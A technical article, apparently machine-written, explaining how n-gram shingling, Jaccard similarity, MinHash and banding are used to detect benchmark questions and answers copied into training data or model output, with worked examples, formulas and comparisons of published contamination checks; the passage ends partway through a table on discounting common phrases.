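# N-gram shingles and Jaccard similarity as a test for benchmark questions and answers copied into generated text

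## What verbatim leakage is and why word runs are compared

Comparing n-gram shingles by Jaccard similarity measures how much exact wording two texts share. The method lists every overlapping run of n consecutive words in each text, where n is often four, and divides the number of distinct runs that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Search-engine engineers developed it in the 1990s to find near-identical web pages. Developers of large language models now use it and several closely related methods to check whether model-written text repeats questions and answers from the benchmarks they use to test models.

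A benchmark is a fixed collection of test examples, called items. Each item has a question, any options or context that go with it, and a reference answer. In MMLU, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, an item is a question, its choices and the correct choice. In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, an item is a function description and a reference implementation.

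A model's score is usually the share of benchmark items it gets right, and readers use it to estimate how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. The estimate is only reliable if the model did not train on the items. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, exact or altered, in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam. They might not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

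Much leakage is unintentional. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, lists three sources: web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test portion. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds teaching materials and solution write-ups, as well as deliberate leakage, where developers add benchmark items to the training data to climb a leaderboard. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web corpus, and classed 27.7% of MMLU's entries as contaminated, along with 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science question set.

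Contamination raises some scores much more than others. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers pretrained dozens of models on corpora containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, a collection of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a French-English model family, continued training one of their models directly on benchmark test data and got a smaller boost than they had expected. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) recomputes the scores of four public models after marking wrong every item that the model had written out unprompted. Over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average drops from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base loses only about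 1.5 points. This adjustment is rough. It could be too large, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, or too small, because the model might have trained on others that it never wrote out.

### Two places where a copy can turn up

Verbatim leakage occurs when model-written text contains a benchmark item word for word, ignoring differences in case, spacing and punctuation. Investigators look for it in two kinds of text, and a match means something different in each.

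One kind of text to check is generated training data. Developers often have a model write new text or rephrase existing web pages, then train another model on the result. If a benchmark item appears in that text, that alone establishes that the training data contain it. The match doesn't show how the item got there. The writing model may have memorised it, the web page being rephrased may have quoted it, or somebody may have supplied benchmark problems as starting material. A developer cleaning the data can delete the document whatever the source, but anyone using the match as evidence about the writing model has to check what text that model was given.

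The other is the output of a model under test, where the investigator usually cannot see the training data and is trying to work out what they contained. In the main experiment of *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the prompt held a few solved examples and one new question, and the software let the model keep writing after it had answered. All four models were base models, which are trained to continue text, so one would expect further questions in the same format. But ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next problems in the HumanEval test set, in order, each with its reference implementation, which nobody would expect by chance. One problem kept the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". The model wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval this way, counting only complete matches of question and reference answer. None of the matched items was in the prompt, so the obvious explanation is that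 they were in the training data.

A verbatim match is weaker evidence of memorisation when the prompt supplies more of the item. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem mathematics benchmark, and checked whether they reproduced the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly. That contrast is good evidence of memorisation, but some endings are easy to guess. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran the same kind of test on seven models, using problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition held after all of them were released. Given 80% of a problem, the models completed it exactly 6.2% of the time, often because only a stock request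 such as "Find m+n" remained. Given 40% or 60%, they never completed a problem exactly.

A benchmark's format can also produce matches. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model with one sentence of a pair in its prompt can produce the other without having trained on it. All four models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had matches for between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two with few matches elsewhere, and the paper does not count those matches as evidence. A match is evidence about training when the matching text is long, hard to predict and absent from the prompt.

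Finding no match is also stronger evidence in a search of the data than in a test of the model. If a full search of generated training data finds no verbatim copy of an item, the data contain none, within the limits of the matching rule. A model that recites no items under test may still have been trained on them, because the prompts may have failed to elicit them or the model may have lost the ability to recite them. Anand found almost no model-specific recall of MATH-500 in two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math bases, although Wu and colleagues had found heavy recall in the 7-billion-parameter base. Anand treats this result as consistent with missed contamination, but not as proof of it.

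### From words to shingles

Both kinds of search need a rule for deciding when two pieces of text match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the strictest rule, which requires the complete question, its options or context, and the reference answer to appear word for word after normalizing case and spacing. This rule raises few false alarms, but it misses a copy of a long question if even one word has changed. The loosest rule would compare only vocabulary, and any two arithmetic problems about shops and apples would then look alike. Comparing runs of consecutive words falls between these extremes. Runs preserve local word order, which two independent writers seldom reproduce for long, and a change in one place leaves the runs elsewhere intact.

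The comparison starts with normalisation, which removes irrelevant differences, such as those in capitalisation, punctuation or formatting commands. The remaining text is a sequence of tokens. A token is the unit the investigator chooses to count, usually a word but sometimes a single character or one of the sub-word pieces into which language models split text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The distinct n-grams of a text form its shingle set. Each member is called a shingle because neighbouring runs overlap like roof tiles.

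The standard example is the line "a rose is a rose is a rose". It has eight words and therefore five runs of four words, one starting at each of the first five positions. Two of those runs are repeats, which leaves three distinct shingles:

- a rose is a
- rose is a rose
- is a rose is

Andrei Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997) gives this example and explains that one can either number the repeats and keep all five runs, or drop the repeats and keep three. The usual definition of a shingle set drops them, which is less informative but more efficient.

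The Jaccard similarity of two shingle sets is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two sets together. It runs from 0, when they share none, to 1, when the sets are identical. Broder compares the rose line with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". With single words as shingles, the two texts share three of five distinct words, a similarity of 0.60. With pairs of words it is 0.50, and with runs of three about 0.43. Extending the calculation to runs of four gives one shared shingle ("a rose is a") out of eight, or 0.125. The similarity falls because longer runs require more words to match in order before a shingle counts as shared.

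### Where the method came from, and where the four came from

Broder worked at Digital Equipment Corporation, whose research labs built the AltaVista search engine in 1995. In *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* (2000), he recalls a colleague, Chuck Thacker, complaining that variants of one document often filled half of the first page of results. Conventional fingerprints, short codes computed from whole documents, could not detect such variants. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint completely, and two copies of a web page often differ in something as small as a date. Broder instead compared sets of shingles. He called the resulting ratio "resemblance", but it is more commonly called Jaccard similarity, after Paul Jaccard, who had arrived at the same ratio long before. Broder also defined containment, the share of one text's shingles that also occur in the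 other, for cases where a short document sits inside a long one.

The engineers could not compare every pair of pages on the web, so they estimated Jaccard similarity from small random samples of each page's shingles, a technique now known as MinHash. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), Broder, Glassman and colleagues applied the method to 30 million documents that AltaVista had collected in April 1996. They grouped pages with a similarity of at least 50% and found 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million documents.

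That run used shingles of ten words. The paper uses four-word shingles only in its rose example. Four's use as a default owes more to teaching. *Near-duplicates and shingling*, a section of a 2008 information-retrieval textbook, repeats the rose example and calls four a typical value for detecting near-duplicate web pages. The restriction to web pages is easy to overlook, but it matters because benchmark questions are much shorter. A typical page in the AltaVista experiment had about 1,000 shingles. A 22-word benchmark question has at most 19 four-word shingles, so a few stock phrases make up a much larger share of it.

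Published contamination checks mostly use longer runs, between 5 and 13 tokens. *IronLLM* (2026), on compact models for robots and other devices, uses 5-grams, as does *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), which checks synthetic office tasks and their attached files. *K2-Horizon* raised its setting from a default of 5 to 8 to require a longer overlap for a match. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) uses 10 in an audit of model-rephrased web text. *Tmax* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, uses 13 and describes that as following standard protocols, while *CHIMERA* (2026), a synthetic reasoning dataset, reports both 8 and 13. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) uses every length from 6 to 13, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed copies. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) uses shorter runs of 3 tokens, though mainly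 to confirm that test items the experimenters had put into the training data were there.

These numbers are not directly comparable. Only *Agent-R$^2$* and *CHIMERA* compute a Jaccard similarity. *Tmax* and the audit of rephrased web text flag any text that shares a single run with a benchmark item, a rule that would be nearly useless if the run were only four common words. The speech study counts sub-word pieces, so its runs of six can be shorter than six words. Reusing an n from a published check therefore requires using the same unit and matching rule.

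### Copies, edited copies and paraphrases

The test's result depends on how closely a copy follows the original wording. An invented arithmetic problem might begin, "A baker sells twelve loaves each morning and half as many each afternoon." This sentence has thirteen words and ten distinct four-word shingles.

A verbatim copy has the same ten, and the similarity is 1. It stays at 1 if the copy is in capitals or has lost its full stop, provided that normalisation removes those differences. (If the copy sits inside a longer text, the extra words pull the score down, which is why containment exists.)

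A small edit can lower the similarity sharply. Broder points out that changing one token affects every shingle that covers it, up to n shingles. Replacing "loaves" with "rolls" in the thirteen-word sentence changes four of its ten shingles. The two versions then share six of fourteen distinct shingles, so the similarity falls to 0.43. Replacing "half" with "twice" as well lowers it to 0.11. The score also takes no account of how an edit changes the problem. Replacing "twelve" with "fifteen" lowers the score exactly as much as replacing "loaves" with "rolls", although only the first edit changes the answer.

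A paraphrase keeps the content but changes the words, as in "Every morning twelve loaves leave the baker's shop, and half that number follow after lunch." Training on this sentence would expose a model to the same facts and calculation as the original, but the two share no run of four words, so their similarity is 0. The same is true of a translation.

Contamination in the full sense includes more than verbatim copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* also counts paraphrases, translations and derivative discussions of benchmark items. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) distinguishes between synthetic data that contain exact benchmark questions, data that contain paraphrases, and data that only resemble a benchmark in topic or style of reasoning. Shingle comparison is designed to detect exact questions. It gives edited questions partial and rather erratic scores,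 and it can miss a paraphrase entirely. *K2-Horizon* states that its scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

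## Computing the shingle sets and their Jaccard similarity

To compare two texts, a program normalises each one, cuts it into tokens and builds its shingle set. In symbols, the Jaccard similarity of two shingle sets A and B is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The whole calculation fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
function shingles(text, n):
    tokens = tokenise(normalise(text))
    S = empty set
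    for i from 1 to length(tokens) - n + 1:
        add the run tokens[i] ... tokens[i+n-1] to S
    return S

function jaccard(text1, text2, n):
    A = shingles(text1, n)
    B = shingles(text2, n)
    if A is empty or B is empty:
        return "too short to compare"
    return size(A ∩ B) / size(A ∪ B)
```

A text of m tokens has m − n + 1 runs of n consecutive tokens if m is at least n. Adding a run that is already in the set has no effect, so removing repeats takes no separate step.

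### One changed word

One example pair is the sentence "a farmer has 12 red hens and sells 5 of them on Monday" and a copy with "brown" in place of "red". Normalisation lower-cases "Monday" in both. Each sentence has 13 words, so it has 13 − 4 + 1 = 10 runs of four words, none repeated.

| First word | Sentence with "red" | Sentence with "brown" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a farmer has 12 | a farmer has 12 |
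| 2 | farmer has 12 red | farmer has 12 brown |
| 3 | has 12 red hens | has 12 brown hens |
| 4 | 12 red hens and | 12 brown hens and |
| 5 | red hens and sells | brown hens and sells |
| 6 | hens and sells 5 | hens and sells 5 |
| 7 | and sells 5 of | and sells 5 of |
| 8 | sells 5 of them | sells 5 of them |
| 9 | 5 of them on | 5 of them on |
| 10 | of them on monday | of them on monday |

The two sentences differ only in the fifth word, which is "red" in one and "brown" in the other. Each sentence has ten four-word shingles. The four that start at words 2 to 5 contain the colour, and the other six are the same in both sentences. The union therefore has 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 shingles, and the Jaccard similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43.

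That is a low score for two sentences that differ in one word out of thirteen, partly because the edit both removes shingles from the intersection and adds new ones to the union. If each text has m distinct shingles and an edit changes c of them, the similarity is (m − c)/(m + c). Replacing "Monday" with "Friday" changes only the last shingle and gives 9/11, or 0.82. In a 100-word problem with 97 distinct shingles, a one-word edit in the middle still changes four shingles, but the score is 93/101, or 0.92.

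### What normalisation should and should not remove

Most programs first normalise the text by making the character encoding uniform, lower-casing, removing punctuation and collapsing runs of spaces. Skipping this step hides real copies. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) examines German translations of ancient Egyptian texts. Editors put brackets around some words in these translations, so one file has "[Werde]" where another has "Werde". After normalisation, 16 of the 50 test translations were identical to a translation in the training data.

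Removing too much causes the opposite error. The textbook section *Near-duplicates and shingling* suggests dropping integers and common HTML tags before shingling, because they produce common shingles that carry no information about duplication. This works for web pages full of dates and counters, but numbers are essential to an arithmetic problem. Suppose someone changes the farmer's 12 hens to 15 and the 5 sold to 7. The old and new sentences share two of their 18 distinct shingles, so they score 0.11. Removing the numbers makes the sentences identical and raises the score to 1, although the problems have different answers. A search for verbatim leakage should therefore keep the numbers. A second pass without them takes little extra computation and can help find problems that somebody made by putting new numbers into an old template.

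Mathematical notation is harder, because the same formula can appear in several forms. LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, writes one half as `\frac{1}{2}`, while a web page may have "1/2". For *WirelessMathBench-XL*, a benchmark of 4,027 mathematical problems about wireless communication, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) lower-case the text, strip LaTeX commands and collapse the spaces. This removes differences in typeface and layout, but a rule that deletes every command also deletes Greek letters, which LaTeX writes as commands.

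Operators can vanish in the same way. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) treats each unbroken stretch of letters, digits and underscores as a token and ignores everything else. Under that rule, "x + y" and "x − y" become the same two tokens, and "3.5" becomes "3" followed by "5". The project also applies NFKC, a Unicode standard that replaces variant characters with plain ones. NFKC turns "x²" into the single token "x2", whereas "x^2" becomes "x" and "2", so two spellings of the same expression no longer match. The developers run a separate search for mathematical text, using a tokeniser that keeps LaTeX commands, numbers and operators. They treat these matches only as leads, because a short shared span may be a common formula.

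Some programs also delete stop words, very common words such as "a", "of" and "on". *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an openly licensed training corpus, does this to focus the n-grams on substantive content. The farmer sentence shrinks to "farmer 12 red hens sells 5 monday", which has four shingles, three of them containing the colour. The red and brown versions then share one shingle out of seven and score 0.14. Each shingle now spans more of the original sentence, so deleting stop words has much the same effect as choosing a larger n.

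Computer code and formal proofs contain names that can change without affecting the content. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a check on theorems written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. The program discards the comments and the proof, leaving only the theorem's statement, and replaces the theorem's name with a neutral one. It then looks for exact matches, so it can find a copy even if the theorem has been renamed.

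### Words, characters or sub-word pieces

The choice of token changes the score at least as much as the cleaning does. These are the results for the red and brown sentences under different settings:

| Setting | Shared | Union | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 12 | 14 | 0.86 |
| Runs of 4 words | 6 | 14 | 0.43 |
| Runs of 4 words, numbers stripped | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Runs of 4 words, stop words removed | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
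| Runs of 4 characters, counting spaces | 45 | 59 | 0.76 |
| Runs of 7 characters, counting spaces | 39 | 59 | 0.66 |
| Runs of 4 sub-word pieces, with "12" split into two digits | 7 | 15 | 0.47 |

Character runs tolerate small edits better than word runs, since a changed word affects a smaller share of them. They also handle misspellings and words that one text joins and the other separates. But short character runs are common to almost all writing in a language. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), on a model that screens prompts for attacks, reports that a filter built on runs of four characters removed 92–96% of the candidate training texts. Few of those can have been copies, and the developers replaced the filter with one that used runs of three words. Longer character runs are more selective. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large open-weight language model, uses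 runs of seven characters, roughly a word and a half of English.

Sub-word pieces are convenient when a developer has already stored the training data in that form, but the scores then depend on one model's tokeniser, which may split a word differently at the start of a line or after a capital letter. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, compared pairs of answers that an image-reading model gave to the same questions. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.34 on single sub-word pieces, 0.27 after they removed common words, and 0.19 on adjacent pairs. Their study was not about contamination, but it shows how much the score for the same texts can change with the way the sets are built.

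Languages written without spaces between words need a different tokenization rule, because splitting Chinese text on whitespace would turn whole clauses into single tokens. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks in Chinese and English, counts each English word as one unit and each Chinese character as half a unit, so a 13-gram covers 13 English words or 26 Chinese characters.

### Sets or counts

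Dropping repeats makes little difference to a benchmark question, which seldom repeats a run of four words. It matters more for generated text, because language models sometimes write the same passage repeatedly. If a model writes the farmer sentence twice in a row, the output has 23 runs of four words, with ten from each copy and three that span the join. Only 13 of these are distinct, and the original sentence contains ten of them, so the similarity is 10/13, or 0.77. Further copies add no new shingles, so the score stays the same.

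A version of Jaccard similarity that keeps counts compares how often each shingle occurs in the two texts, then divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. It gives 10/23, or 0.43, when the generated text contains two copies of the question, and 10/36, or 0.28, when it contains three. The set version is better for finding leaked items, because a model that recites a question three times has leaked it at least as much as one that recites it once.

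### Texts shorter than n

A text with fewer than n tokens has an empty shingle set. Many benchmark answers are this short, such as a name, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The Jaccard formula gives zero divided by zero for two empty sets, so a programmer has to decide what the result should be.

One common convention sets the similarity of two empty sets to 1. Bendre and colleagues adopt it, and it makes sense for them because their sets contain single tokens and are empty only when a response is empty. With four-word shingles, the convention would be a serious mistake. Every one-word answer has an empty shingle set, so "Paris" and "seventeen" would count as a perfect match. Setting the value to 0 instead would miss real matches, since "Paris" would score 0 against "Paris". When only one of the sets is empty, the formula always gives 0, even if the longer text contains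 the short one.

The safest course is to return no score for short texts, as the pseudocode does, and to handle them by another rule. A program can require the two normalised texts to be identical, or join the answer to its question and shingle the two together. An exact match between very short texts is weak evidence of copying, because two writers can easily produce the same few words. *daVinci-Prover* therefore automatically confirms a match between formal statements only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. Problems in ordinary language must have at least 12 content tokens and match in full.

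A minimum length leaves every shorter item unchecked. *MidTool* (2026), which presents a synthetic dataset for teaching models to use software tools, checked the data with decon, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to lower decon's minimum length to cover the short items in its benchmarks. A report of "no matches" should therefore give the number of items that were long enough to test.

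### Estimating the similarity with MinHash

Comparing one pair of texts is fast, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Leskovec (2025), in lecture slides for a Stanford course on large datasets, calculates that a million documents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million comparisons a second. Ten million documents would take more than a year. A contamination check only needs to compare benchmark items with documents, but 10,000 items and 100 million documents still form 10¹² pairs.

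MinHash replaces each shingle set with a short list of numbers for estimating the similarity. It gives every shingle a numerical code, usually 64 bits long, then puts all possible codes into a random order and records which of each text's shingles comes first. The method works because the probability that two texts have the same first shingle equals their Jaccard similarity.

Broder proves this as follows. Let π be the random order, so that π(x) is the position of shingle x, and let A and B be non-empty shingle sets. Consider the shingle x that comes first in A ∪ B. There are two cases.

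- If x is in both A and B, it comes first in each of them, and the two minima are equal.
- If x is in only one of them, say A, then the minimum of A is π(x). Every shingle in B has a later position, so the minimum of B is larger and the two differ.

The minima therefore agree exactly when x belongs to A ∩ B. Because the order is random, each member of A ∪ B is equally likely to come first, and |A ∩ B| of them lie in the intersection. Hence

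$$P\big(\min \pi(A)=\min \pi(B)\big)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=J(A,B)$$

For the two farmer sentences, any of 14 shingles could come first, and six of those would give a match.

A single random order gives only a yes or a no. The program therefore repeats the procedure with k independent orders, stores the k minima as the text's signature, and estimates J as the share of positions at which two signatures agree. Each position is like a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability J, so the standard error of the estimate is

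$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{k}}$$

Broder mentions k = 100 as a possible choice, and *Near-duplicates and shingling* uses 200. The standard error for the farmer pair is about 0.05 with 100 hashes and 0.035 with 200. Halving the error takes four times as many hashes.

A truly random order of 2⁶⁴ codes is too large to store, so programs scramble the codes with hash functions instead, and the theorem then holds only approximately. Broder expects simple random linear functions to be good enough in practice.

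Signatures don't save space for short texts. The farmer sentence has ten shingles, so a signature of 100 numbers is ten times as long as the list it replaces. For benchmark items, the reason to compute signatures is to find similar pairs without comparing every pair.

### Finding candidate pairs by banding

Banding cuts each signature of k numbers into b bands of r numbers, with k = br. The program files every text under the contents of each of its bands, and two texts become a candidate pair if they agree on all r numbers in at least one band. For a pair with similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s^r and fails to agree with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance that the pair becomes a candidate is

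$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

The same 100 hashes can make a strict filter or a loose one, depending on how the program divides them:

| True similarity | Chance with 20 bands of 5 | Chance with 50 bands of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02% | 39.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.6% | 87.0% |
| 0.43 | 25.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.80 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 20 bands of five, the search would miss the farmer pair about three times in four. With 50 bands of two, it would almost certainly find the pair, but also a great many others that share only a stock phrase. Settings from a web-cleaning program are likely to be far too strict for edited benchmark items. Broder's filter for AltaVista used six groups of 14 numbers and required at least two groups to agree. It was meant to catch nearly identical pages, and it missed fewer than 1% of page pairs with a similarity above 0.975. The farmer pair would have had less than one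 chance in a billion of being detected.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that retrieves likely matches by MinHash and banding, then computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate and accepts only those that reach the threshold. The exact step removes every false candidate, but the report notes that it cannot recover a pair that the banding missed. The pipeline can also miss a short question inside a much longer document, because such a pair has a low Jaccard similarity.

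### Indexing the benchmark instead

A benchmark is tiny compared with a training corpus, so a simpler method is possible. The program stores the shingles of every benchmark item in a lookup table that maps each shingle to the items containing it. It then reads through the corpus and looks up every run of n tokens. It doesn't have to keep anything about the corpus in memory after reading it, and it finds every shared run because it doesn't sample.

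Li and colleagues checked *WirelessMathBench-XL* this way. Its 4,027 problems yield about 311,000 distinct 13-grams from the questions and their background, excluding the answers. One workstation running 16 parallel processes compared these with 12.9 billion 13-grams from a public collection of scientific papers, using about 6 GB of memory. Another run over three billion 13-grams of mathematical source code took just under seven minutes. Memory use depends on the size of the benchmark and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. A company with a private corpus could run the same program and publish the counts without releasing the text.

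Li and colleagues count matching runs across the whole corpus, which is different from measuring Jaccard similarity. The problem with the highest total had 159 hits, but these were spread over 75 documents, about two in each, and the stored matches were standard notation for defining a graph. The problem's source paper was also newer than the corpus, so the corpus could not have contained it.

The same table can give exact Jaccard similarities if the program keeps its counts separately for each document. It needs the number of distinct shingles that a document shares with an item, together with the sizes of the two sets, because

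$$|A\cup B|=|A|+|B|-|A\cap B|$$

For the farmer pair, the union has 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 shingles, as before. Dividing the number of shared shingles by |A| instead of by the size of the union gives containment, so one pass over the corpus can produce both scores.

*MixtureVitae* leaves exam instructions and other boilerplate out of the table because they would match thousands of uncontaminated documents. It also removes any 13-gram that occurs in a benchmark's own training portion, since developers may legitimately train on that. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute's language models, the decon program keeps common n-grams but gives them less weight than rare ones when it adds up the score for a match. The version that *K2-Horizon* uses starts from the first matching run and extends the match token by token. It also stores the question, the answer and any accompanying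 passage separately, so that a document containing only the question scores lower than one containing the whole item.

*Infini-gram mini* indexes the corpus instead of the benchmarks. It then looks up overlapping 50-character pieces of each benchmark item and reports the share that occur anywhere in the corpus. Building the index is a large job, but afterwards anyone can check a new benchmark without reading the corpus again. However, the pieces may come from different documents, so a high share does not prove that any single document contains the item. For a developer with one corpus and a fixed list of benchmarks, the benchmark-side table is easier, and it records which document each match came from.

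## Choosing n: common phrases against small edits

A larger n produces fewer false matches but misses more edited copies. Unrelated texts seldom share a long run of words, so a larger n lowers their score. But changing one word alters up to n shingles, so a larger n also lowers the score of slightly edited copies. No value of n avoids both errors, and how serious each one is depends mainly on how long the benchmark items are and how formulaic their wording is.

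### The cost of one changed word

When an edit changes c of a text's m distinct shingles, the similarity is (m − c)/(m + c), as the farmer sentences showed. In a text of L words with no repeated runs, m is L − n + 1. Replacing one word makes c equal to n, provided that at least n − 1 words stand on each side and the new word doesn't recreate a run already in the text. Hence

$$J=\frac{L-2n+1}{L+1}=1-\frac{2n}{L+1}$$

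The union is the same size for every n, so each extra word in the run costs the same amount, 2/(L + 1). For a 30-word question that is about 0.065. The table gives the similarity after one replacement in the middle of texts of four lengths:

| Words in the text | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
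| 120 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

(The formula does not cover 15 words with n = 13, because too few words stand on each side. All three shingles contain the middle word, so the score is still 0.)

The effect of n depends on its ratio to L, the length of the text in words. Runs of eight words behave almost exactly the same on a 60-word problem as runs of four do on a 30-word one. An n that works well on web pages or long word problems can therefore be far too large for one-line questions.

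A larger n also makes the score depend more on where the edit falls. The first word of a text belongs to only one shingle, while a word in the middle can belong to as many as n. Changing the first word of a 30-word question gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.93 with n = 4 and 0.89 with n = 13. Changing a middle word gives 0.74 with n = 4 and 0.16 with n = 13.

### Several edits, insertions and cuts

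When k changed words stand at least n words apart, each breaks its own n shingles, and

$$J=\frac{L-n+1-kn}{L-n+1+kn}$$

For a 30-word text and n = 4, two such changes reduce the Jaccard similarity to 0.54, three to 0.38 and four to 0.26. Neighbouring changes lower the score less because they alter many of the same shingles. A block of c changed words alters n + c − 1 shingles, so three changed words in a row alter six shingles instead of twelve and leave the score at 0.64.

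The worst case is a change in every nth word. Compare these two sentences:

- A train leaves the station at noon and travels north at sixty miles per hour.
- A train leaves its station at noon then travels north at 60 miles per hour.

The two texts describe the same journey and share 12 of their 15 words. But the fourth, eighth and twelfth words differ, so every run of four words contains a changed word and the similarity is 0. It is 0.65 with single words, 0.40 with pairs and 0.18 with runs of three. In a long text, changing every fourth word leaves three quarters of the words intact but still reduces the four-word similarity to 0.

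An editor can remove every shared shingle from an L-word text by changing as few as L/n words, rounded down. For a 30-word question, that is seven words when n is 4, three when n is 8 and two when n is 13.

Inserting a word costs slightly less than replacing one. The insertion breaks only the n − 1 shingles that spanned the gap, although it adds n new ones. Deleting a word does the reverse, breaking n and adding n − 1. Provided that enough words stand on each side, the scores are

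$$J_{\text{insert}}=\frac{L-2n+2}{L+1},\qquad J_{\text{delete}}=\frac{L-2n+1}{L}$$

Inserting or deleting one word in the middle of a 30-word question gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.77 at n = 4, and replacing one gives 0.74. Adding a word after every third word can bring the score to zero, because no run of four original words survives, even though the copy still contains the whole question in its original order.

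Moving a block of text lowers the score comparatively little. Swapping the two halves of a 30-word question removes three four-word shingles at the old join and adds three at the new one, for a score of 0.80. Shuffling one-word answer options lowers the score more, because hardly any four-word shingle lies inside a single option.

### Stock phrases that make unrelated questions look alike

Two questions about quite different things show the opposite error:

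- Which of the following is the main ingredient of traditional Japanese miso?
- Which of the following is a common symptom of untreated iron deficiency?

Each question has 12 words, so it has nine four-word shingles. They share only the phrase "which of the following is", which contains two of those shingles. The union has 9 + 9 − 2 = 16 shingles, and the Jaccard similarity is 2/16, or 0.125. In general, a shared phrase of p words adds p − n + 1 shared shingles if p is at least n, and none if it is shorter.

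The next table compares that score with the score of a real but edited copy, in which "chief" replaces "main" in the miso question.

| n | Edited copy | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

With n = 6, the stock opening no longer counts as a match, but the edited copy shares only one shingle with the original. With n = 8, the two pairs are indistinguishable.

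This table makes very short runs look better than they are, because it contains only one unrelated question. A real search compares each item with thousands or millions of texts, some of which will use much the same vocabulary. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a data-mining textbook, recommends making shingles long enough that any given shingle is unlikely to appear in any given document. It measures length in characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27⁵, or about 14 million, possible five-character shingles, far more than an email contains. Because some letters are more common than others, the chapter advises calculating as if there were only 20 characters, which gives 3.2 million. It considers five characters enough for emails and nine safe for research articles.

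A run of four English words usually covers about 20 characters, so a typical one easily satisfies the rule. But "which of the following" is rare in novels and extremely common in exam papers, and a benchmark check mostly compares exam questions with text that resembles them. The rule therefore has to hold for the most common shingles in that kind of text, not just for the average shingle in English.

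Stock phrases can run to 13 words or more. Microsoft's Phi-4 developers found so many that they keep a list of 13-word runs that do not count as matches. One example in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", which is left over from a set of answer options after cleaning. *SRPO* (2026), which presents a training method for reasoning models, searched a training set for runs of eight sub-word pieces from seven benchmarks. The only three matches were in MATH-500, and all were common phrases like "find the value of x such that". Removing the three problems changed the model's score from 81.2 to 81.0.

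Names and dates can also cause false matches. In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, a trivia question about Germany's government between the wars matched a passage on American foreign policy and a biography of a US pilot because both contained the phrase "in the 1920s and early 1930s".

Programmers describe functions in a standard form, with openings such as "Returns a list of" and fixed headings for inputs and outputs. Prompt templates add another source of repetition in generated data. A developer may send the same template to a model a million times, and any wording the template imposes can appear in every result. If the template imitates a benchmark's format, every result will share shingles with every benchmark item.

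### Discounting common phrases

Instead of lengthening every run, a program can give common phrases less influence or none. The table applies several treatments to the miso question, always with n = 4:

| Treatment | Edited copy | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Remove the two stock shingles from the sets | 0.27 | 0 |
| Weight shingles by rarity | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Delete stop words before shingling | 0.20 | 0 |
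| Treat "which of the following" as one word | 0.20 | 0 |

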